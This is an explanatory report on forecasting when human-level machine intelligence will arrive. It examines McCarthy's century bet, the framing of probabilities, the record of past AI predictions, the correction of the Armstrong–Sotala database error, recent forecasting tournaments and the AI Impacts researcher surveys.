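# Forecasting machine intelligence within a century when the needed breakthroughs are unknown

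## What does "machine intelligence this century" claim?

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1950s, spent decades answering the question of when it would match people. He gave one of his last answers in *From here to human-level AI* (2007), a paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He began the abstract by stating that human-level AI will come, but that it almost certainly needs new ideas, so its date "cannot be reliably predicted—maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". He would still be "inclined to bet on this 21st century". By human-level AI he meant roughly what others call machine intelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

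His grounds for the three were quite different. On whether it will come, McCarthy (2004) treated intelligence, in the slides for a talk, as a hard scientific problem of a kind that scientists have solved before, and added that people can make computers do anything that people do. On the date, McCarthy (2007) reported in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, that a few people expected to get there by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast knowledge bases. Most researchers, he wrote, thought that fundamental new ideas were necessary, "and therefore it cannot be predicted" when the goal will be reached.

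He thought the computers of thirty years before were already fast enough, if only someone had known how to program them. If hardware were the shortage, a forecaster could estimate the year by extending the curve of computer speed to the required level, but there is no such curve for ideas. In the 2004 slides he says more bluntly that AI has no Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and that neither a thousandfold gain in computer speed nor "bigger neural nets" will be enough. Much of what the next two decades brought was bigger neural networks, and researchers still dispute whether he was wrong about them.

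Someone can bet on machine intelligence this century and still hold that nobody can name the date it will arrive. Earthquake forecasting has the same combination. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) requires a prediction to name a date and time, a location and a magnitude, and it states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. It still publishes probabilities. *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (Quarnstrom, 2026) reports the latest USGS figure for the San Francisco Bay Area, a 74.1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or stronger within thirty years. A homeowner can buy insurance based on that probability without knowing when an earthquake might happen.

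McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years doesn't rule the bet out either, but the odds depend on how one spreads the probability over the range, which he did not specify. Spreading it evenly over the years puts only about 18% before the end of 2100, which makes for a poor bet. Spreading it evenly over multiples, so that the stretch from 5 to 50 years gets the same weight as the stretch from 50 to 500, gives a chance of about 63% for this century, with even odds by 2057. People who say "maybe five, maybe five hundred" probably have something like the second spread in mind.

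### Milestone, window, probability

A forecast that anyone can check needs a milestone (what exactly is to happen), a window (by when) and a probability. In a class transcribed by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, complained that prominent pundits leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. McCarthy gave a milestone and a window, but only a lower limit on the probability. Someone "inclined to bet" at even stakes must think the chance is better than 50%, but 55% and 95% both fit. People interpret loose wording of this sort very differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey in which Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people what various phrases meant to them. Most put a "real possibility" anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

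Three statements that newspapers might well report in the same words differ a good deal once the parts are in place:

| Statement | Where the probability lies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "It will come in 2060" | All on one year | Arrival in any other year |
| "50% by 2060" | Half up to the end of 2060, half later or never | No single outcome; only a long run of such forecasts |
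| "90% by 2100" | Nine tenths up to the end of 2100, one tenth later or never | No arrival by then, strongly but not conclusively |

In the middle row, 2060 is the forecaster's median year, the year by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The other half of her probability lies after 2060, so arrival in either 2045 or 2090 would be compatible with her forecast. Readers often mistake a median year for a predicted date. Forecasters call a full set of such probabilities, year by year, a timeline.

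The other quantity worth having is the yearly chance, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. USGS's explainer *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives the usual recipe: take the average rate of past events, assume that it stays constant, and work out the odds for the next so many years. With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance that nothing happens is 99% after one year, 99% of 99% after two, and so on. After 69 years it has fallen to a half, so the median year is 69 years away. (The most likely single year, oddly enough, is always the next one, because every later year counts only if all the earlier ones passed without the event.)

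In the last two rows of the table, "90% by 2100" is a bolder forecast than "50% by 2060", even though its date is later. Converting each to a constant yearly chance, counted from the end of 2026, shows the difference. "90% by 2100" requires about 3% a year, which puts the median year at 2049. "50% by 2060" requires only about 2% a year, which gives 78% by 2100.

Earthquakes stop being a good guide here because seismologists can estimate a rate from past earthquakes, whereas machine intelligence has never arrived before. The Bay Area figure also rose, from 72% in 2014, because no large earthquake had struck since. A forecaster has to assume or argue either that the odds of machine intelligence rise in the same way as research accumulates, or that they stay flat, like the odds of rolling a six after many failed rolls.

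The claim also depends on when it is made, because the number of years left in the century changes. In 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century, 35 years were left. There were 93 left when McCarthy made his bet in 2007, and there are 74 left at the end of 2026. At a constant yearly chance of 1%, the chance of machine intelligence within those periods is 30%, 61% and 52%. An even bet in 2007 required a yearly chance of only about 0.75%. A forecaster who has kept to that rate since then and learned nothing new should now put the chance by the end of the century at 42%. Anyone who repeats McCarthy's bet today therefore needs a reason to think the yearly chance is higher than 0.75%.

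### What "optimistic" means

People who call such a forecast optimistic may mean that it is too early, which can be known only once the date has passed without the machine being built. McCarthy once set a goal that proved too early in this sense. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

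Or they may mean that the forecaster is more confident than her evidence allows, whatever happens later. Someone who gives machine intelligence a 99% chance by 2100 on a hunch is overconfident even if it arrives in 2040. Someone who in 1965 gave it a 60% chance by 2000 was too early, but whether he was also unreasonable depends on what he could have known at the time.

Naming a date too soon and being too sure of it often have the same cause, which is underestimating how much is missing. An earlier version of McCarthy's *From here to human-level AI* calls Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1954 were the first to start programming computers for general intelligence, "over-optimistic", because they had an inadequate idea of what the job involved. Their General Problem Solver treated all problem solving as turning one expression into another by permitted steps.

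"Optimistic" also has the everyday meaning of hopeful about the consequences. When the website Edge asked scientists in 2007 what they were optimistic about, McCarthy (2007), in *World Peace*, chose world politics, after remarking that people already knew him for his optimism about material progress. This kind of optimism is separate from expectations about dates, since a person can expect machine intelligence in ten years and dread it. From here on, "optimistic" means either too early or too confident, and the intended meaning is specified each time.

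### New ideas and more of the same

McCarthy's refusal to give a date depends on the phrase "new ideas", which needs a definition. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea needed to reach the milestone because more computing power, data and engineering would not be enough without it. Incremental progress is what those three can achieve with existing ideas.

Public-key cryptography is one of the clearest breakthroughs in computing. Before it, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first needed a safe channel to share a key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. Running the old ciphers faster would not have achieved this, because people would still have needed a safe way to share the key.

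Computer chess, by contrast, reached its milestone of beating a world champion through incremental progress. McCarthy wrote that a program using brute force and known heuristics has to look at 200 million positions per second to do this, and engineers can plot their progress towards a number like that. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. The milestone did not require understanding, and McCarthy was not much impressed by a program that substituted computation for it. He compared the contest to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

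People disagree about Go. In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and blamed a missing intellectual mechanism. Human players divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each separately and then consider how they interact, and nobody had worked out how to program this. He expected research to overcome the problem "sooner or later". In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined neural networks, training on games against itself and a tree search that samples lines of play at random.

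Whether AlphaGo was incremental or a breakthrough depends on whether a new combination counts as a new idea, because the definition turns on whether more computing power, data and engineering would have been enough without one. Researchers had published every ingredient years earlier, and DeepMind added scale and skilled engineering, but no ingredient came close on its own and someone had to see how they would fit together. Nobody wrote down the mechanism that McCarthy thought was missing. If the networks use something like it, they learned it from games. So an expert can be right that current programs lack an ability and still be wrong about what it will take to supply it.

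Slow progress is weak evidence that a breakthrough is missing. A commenter on *An AI New Timer*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggested that human behaviour may depend on a few big innovations and a great many small ones, and that AI researchers might already have all the big ones. To researchers, that situation would feel much like McCarthy's, with hard problems everywhere and no end in sight. The forecasts would differ, though, because small innovations arrive steadily enough to count.

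### Which milestone?

Forecasters define machine intelligence in different ways, though this report has so far treated it as one event. McCarthy's milestone in 2007 was programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. He took this to include handling situations where nobody has decided in advance which facts matter. His favourite illustration was an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended solution is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, but a student might also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A grader has to judge such replies, and no list of relevant facts drawn up beforehand would cover them all.

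McCarthy complained that other researchers set themselves easier goals by leaving the awkward parts of a task to people. For example, MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. By McCarthy's account, it did better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It did not represent patients, hospitals or death. A forecaster who had predicted that a program would outperform doctors at diagnosing blood infections could have claimed success in 1974, even though no program could do a doctor's job when McCarthy wrote 33 years later.

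Other definitions are more demanding. McCarthy's earlier lecture, *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), set the goal at machines "more capable than humans" and judged it probably far off. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. McCarthy's goal did not require machines to be cheaper or to be better at every task, and a single difficult task can delay the latter for a long time. Forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the group's 2023 survey, the median year was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

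## How have earlier forecasts fared?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the computer in the 1930s, made two forecasts about machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he expected that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, a colleague asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and he thought a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance. The two forecasts are compatible because unlimited questioning is a much harder test than a five-minute chat.

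### Dates from 1950 to 2000

The researchers who founded AI as a field a few years later mostly gave shorter windows. Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965, but Open Philanthropy dates it to 1960, so the window closed in 1980 or 1985. Open Philanthropy also doubts that Simon meant machine intelligence, because he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do. Simon's claim about capability made no exceptions, and machines had not met it by 1985.

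In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Many early researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding thinking in general, so they expected success at chess to lead to success at other tasks.

In 1959, I. J. Good estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" was twenty years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his estimate was 1978. In 1965 he gave an ultraintelligent machine better than even odds before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, so he thought the machine was about 24 years away, compared with 20 in 1959.

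Marvin Minsky, who later co-led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The most embarrassing forecast attributed to him appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and he probably didn't. The article has other faults: it calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and it describes a robot as fit to roam the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

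McCarthy's refusal to name a date is nearly as old as these forecasts. In a 1977 article that Open Philanthropy found, he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins" and about a third of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. He estimated that this would take five to five hundred years, and he gave the same range in 2007.

In the 1990s some forecasters began to base their predictions on the speed of computers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

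| Forecast | Milestone | Window closes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Fools an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Turing, 1952 | Stands a chance with no questions barred | Not before 2052 | Open |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Any work that a person can do | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | End of 2000 | Missed |
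| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | A generation, so the mid-1990s | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superhuman AI | About 2033 | Open |

The misses in the last column were almost inevitable. Machine intelligence has not arrived, so every forecast whose window has closed is a miss. The misses show that these particular people chose windows that were much too short. They can't show how often forecasts of machine intelligence come too early in general, because nobody can yet score the longer forecasts, which might turn out to be right or too late.

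Most of these forecasters also didn't say how sure they were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists this among the reasons why old long-range forecasts were not very informative, along with imprecise wording and the lack of any baseline to compare them with. Good did give a probability in 1965, but only "more probable than not", so one miss is weak evidence against him. Minsky's miss is harder to excuse because he wrote that he was convinced.

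### The forecasts that nobody quotes

Other scientists of the time were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, which might be very difficult to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Neither Shannon nor Pierce gave a date, so they don't appear in tables like the one above.

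In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI were polled on when computers would show adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the following year. According to Open Philanthropy, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said in twenty to fifty, and 42% said in more than fifty. But AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost all expected it to take more than twenty years. The two accounts agree only if most of the 27% chose exactly "20 years" from a short list of options, which they probably did.

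The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is further ahead than the thirty to forty years in almost every survey since, although the respondents had seen far less of AI's difficulties. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the answers could still have turned out to be right. The fifty-year mark has since passed, so about six in ten of the respondents were too early. The largest group, the 42% who said more than fifty years, were right but are rarely quoted.

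Michie's respondents gave forecasts when asked, whereas the people in the table volunteered theirs. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why volunteers tend to predict earlier dates. People prefer to share views that others will find surprising. Someone who expects machine intelligence in ten years has an urgent reason to write a book about it, while someone who expects it in a hundred will probably write about something else. Optimists about AI are also more likely to become AI researchers. And if ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting machine intelligence in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it.

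People who collect forecasts can also bias the record by leaving out skeptical ones. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. One widely used database recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no".

AI Impacts estimates the combined effect at less than a decade, based on how much earlier the median forecast date is in public statements than in surveys. The gap may have been wider in the 1960s. Simon predicted machine intelligence within twenty years, while the typical researcher surveyed in 1972 predicted it within fifty, though some of that difference must come from researchers growing more cautious in between.

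Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at which ten researchers, including McCarthy and Michie, discussed the social consequences of machine intelligence. They claimed that it was too early to speculate about those consequences, and she argues that this was disingenuous. Her criticism concerns consequences rather than dates, but it is a reason not to treat every cautious remark from the period as a sincere estimate.

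### A database of predictions and its error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to count forecasts systematically. It uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for comparison. He took the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one, and the midpoint if there was a range. Where the wording was loose, as in "within thirty years", he judged from the passage whether it meant a range or an end date.

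The paper found that experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions it attributes to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make forecasters' work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. The paper also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

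Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise doesn't help in predicting when AI will arrive. Their data didn't quite support this, because experts and non-experts can name similar dates and still differ in accuracy. They repeated the claim with a third author two years later, and other writers adopted it.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a mistake in reading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 entries had this label, which applied to experts who relied on intuition and to laypeople who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an actual argument would therefore have counted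 as a non-expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article seems to have counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by occupation. Of the predictions by researchers working on AGI, 54% fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers'. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner than the other groups because they know more, or because people who expect it soon are the ones who choose to work on it, and we can't tell which from the data.

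After the correction, the forecasts still cluster at around twenty years, though less strongly, for every group except the outsiders. But the sample is rather narrow. Open Philanthropy sorted 65 of the individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

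Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggests a simpler explanation for the cluster than career interest. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years by default, because a sooner date needs a visible path and a later one sounds overconfident. He reads the data as showing that the median forecast had moved about one year later for every year that passed.

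It can be reasonable to keep pushing back the predicted date. Someone who believes machine intelligence has a constant yearly chance of about 3.4% of arriving will always have a median date two decades away, however long the wait has been. But if that had been the true rate since AI research began in 1956, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without machine intelligence would have been only about 9%. The long wait is therefore evidence against a constant twenty-year forecast, though it doesn't refute it.

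Even when we have correctly identified the experts, it is hard to know in advance whom to believe. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared the optimistic proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI research, with criticism by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in the field. They say the Dartmouth scientists deserved more trust by every reasonable measure available at the time, but Dreyfus turned out to be right.

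### When forecasters were too slow

After the early failures, researchers grew wary of promising machine intelligence soon. In the 2020s, many forecasters instead underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records, mostly on geopolitical questions) estimated future scores on standard tests for language models. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results. The experts had assigned 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3% to the result on MATH, a set of competition problems. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, a reading test with long passages.

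The three outcomes were not independent, since the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores. Multiplying the superforecasters' three probabilities, which gives roughly one in 740, therefore overstates how badly they did. The results were closer to one bad surprise than to three, and that surprise was fairly mild for the experts.

The pattern continued after 2022. The same institute runs a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who periodically answer questions about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored some of the panel's forecasts, and some of his own, against what had happened by October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for hype.

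| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

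The 80% time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes four times out of five. The revenue figures are a company's current sales scaled up to a full year.

For the programming test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is lower than Todd's figure. The difference may be due to changes in the test's questions over time. But the median expert had expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030, so even the lower figure came about five years early.

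By Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd expected faster progress than most, but his two clear misses on the panel were also underestimates. One was the programming test, where he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and the other was in mathematics, where nearly everyone was badly wrong. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seems on track.

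He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in the wrong way. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress would double it again, rather than add another couple of points. A later doubling from 10% to 20% looks much larger, though the rate is the same.

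Longer-range forecasts may also have been wrong. The best-known forecast from 2020 was based on computing power and centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that now looks about twenty years too late. However, this judgement relies on what forecasters currently expect, since the predicted machine hasn't arrived.

### When forecasters were too fast

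Todd finds that recent forecasts by the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. At the upper end, they were off by a factor of three, not much better than Simon's chess forecast, which was off by a factor of four. But even then the delay was only a year, because the forecasts covered a short period.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within a few years. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development it placed two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. The scenario underestimated revenue growth. It projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

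Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, made a clearer mistake. In 2016 he predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years, because computers would read scans better. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining why this was "way early". He says that hospitals do more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, and that he had based his idea of the profession on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted scans. His prediction was closer to right about the machines than about the job, since he says around a hundred systems for reading scans are now approved.

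Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They predicted its test scores less accurately. Anyone who had assumed that high scores would quickly transform employment would have been wrong, as Hinton was.

### How far to trust a scorecard

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own. He was candid about his misses, but they all support the conclusion that AI progress is easy to underestimate. That conclusion suits him, because readers had dismissed his best-known article as hype. He counts five forecasts on the panel, three inside his stated ranges and two far too slow. The panel's many misses are also not independent, since a single change of pace in 2024 could have produced most of them.

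The choice of questions matters more than who does the grading. A question that resolves within eighteen months usually concerns something easy to measure, such as a test with an answer key. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill real jobs. It cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected. If Naam is right, forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores may still have overestimated what those scores mean for real work.

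In an earlier set of questions, the direction of error depended on what was being forecast. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many people. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The combined forecasts had been too low for test scores but too high for computing power and the number of research publications. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions had found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. Lowering forecasts of test scores to correct for this would have made them less accurate, just as language models began to improve rapidly.

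Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent AGI over the same years were far off. He and Todd disagree less than it seems, because Marcus is judging claims about AGI itself, while Todd mostly judged tests and sales. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that its panel expected much slower progress than the company leaders who warned of imminent superintelligence. Events have since moved towards the leaders' view on the short-range questions, but superintelligence has not arrived.

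### Correcting for the record

Adding some years to every forecast of machine intelligence is a common but unreliable response to this history, because not all past forecasts were too early. It would have improved Simon's forecast, but it would have made the median expert of 2025 even more wrong about programming and the answer of the largest group in Michie's poll less accurate. Subtracting years because of what happened in 2025 and 2026 is no safer, since we can't tell from a run of surprising test results how many tests remain before machine intelligence.

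The record counts against confident predictions of a narrow range of dates. Experts misjudged the next year's score on a published test, even though they could look up the current score and the trend behind it. Someone predicting the year machine intelligence will arrive has no such score or trend to consult, and gets no feedback to learn from. This applies equally to a researcher who is certain it will arrive in 2029 and to one who is certain it won't arrive before 2080.

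This record has much less bearing on McCarthy's bet on the 21st century. The failed forecasts of machine intelligence in the table covered about twenty to thirty-five years. His bet, made in 2007, covered 93 years, and no forecast period that long has ended yet. Turing's forecast of "at least a hundred years" can't come true before 2052.

Muehlhauser reviewed much of this history in 2015 and 2016 and estimated a 70% chance that machine intelligence was between 10 and 120 years away. He added that if he forgot this answer and were asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years. His only confident claim about the date was that machine intelligence would not exist within ten years, which was correct.

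## Is "this century" an optimistic forecast now?

McCarthy's bet required only a better than even chance of machine intelligence by the end of 2100. Most researchers and forecasters who give probabilities today put that chance near 80%, which makes the bet cautious by comparison. But the estimates fall to about 50% when the question is about occupations instead of tasks, and a sizeable minority of AI researchers thinks machine intelligence probably won't arrive this century.

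### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best series of comparable answers comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reused almost all the 2016 questions and again invited researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey kept the questions and widened the invitations to six venues. AI Impacts ran the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026.

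Two of the questions concern machines that can do work better and more cheaply than human workers. High-level machine intelligence applies this standard to every task, and full automation of labour to every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to judge what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

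| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after that |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates for the first three surveys, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives those for the latest.

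In 2016, the date by which forecasters saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. By the end of 2024, it was 18 years away. Muehlhauser found that the median forecast used to get about a year later with each passing year, but since 2016 this date has become earlier. A sceptic could reply that failed forecasts have traditionally clustered around twenty years ahead, which is close to 18.

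The largest shift, 13 years, came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. It isn't clear what the respondents had learned. Both surveys also covered 32 specific tasks, and Grace and colleagues report that the dates for these moved earlier by only one year on average, and that 11 moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so these dates had less room to shift. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general sense of the pace of progress more than their view of any particular ability.

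For a bet on the century, the median year matters less than the shape of the forecast curve after it. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gives, then averages the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, the median year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, gives more of that curve, which reaches 20% in 2031 but doesn't reach 80% until 2110.

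If the yearly chance were constant and the median the same, the probability of machine intelligence would reach 92% by 2110. The average curve rises more slowly because it combines the forecasts of people who disagree. Those who expect machine intelligence soon produce the early rise, and those who doubt it hold the average down for the rest of the century. So researchers in 2023 collectively put the probability of machine intelligence by 2100 at a little under 80%, which is lower than their median year of 2047 might suggest.

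### How the wording moves the date

For full automation of labour, the 2023 curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (from Adamczewski's table; the published figure is 2116) and 80% in 2843. This put the chance by 2100 at just under half. The median in the latest survey is 2098, so McCarthy's bet now has a slightly better than even chance on this question.

It is hard to see how the two milestones could be 56 years apart. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that if we took the 2023 dates literally, machines would be better than people at everything, including AI research, for two human generations before they could do every occupation.

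Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they describe several differences between the questions. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the one about occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest case probably pushes the date back. (The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, which is their own line of work. Healthcare came third.)

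Respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. Slow adoption could explain part of the 56-year gap, but probably not all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will actually do half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. That estimate leaves out physical jobs, where adoption may well be slower.

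Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The second group's median answers were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

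Since AI Impacts assigned people at random, the two halves presumably held much the same views. Someone asked when the chance will reach 90% must accept that it will get there, while someone asked for a probability can answer 0%. This may partly explain the different answers, but nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate ones. After curve fitting, the two forms put the median 17 and 34 years away (about 2040 and 2057). AI Impacts weights them equally to get its headline year of 2047.

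Adamczewski goes further and combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because he considers them two descriptions of the same event. He also uses the median curve instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the forecasts is reasonable if the gap between them comes only from the wording, but much less so if respondents had different events in mind. His stronger argument is practical. When AI Impacts publishes two dates, readers nearly always pick the earlier one, which is for tasks. Of 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

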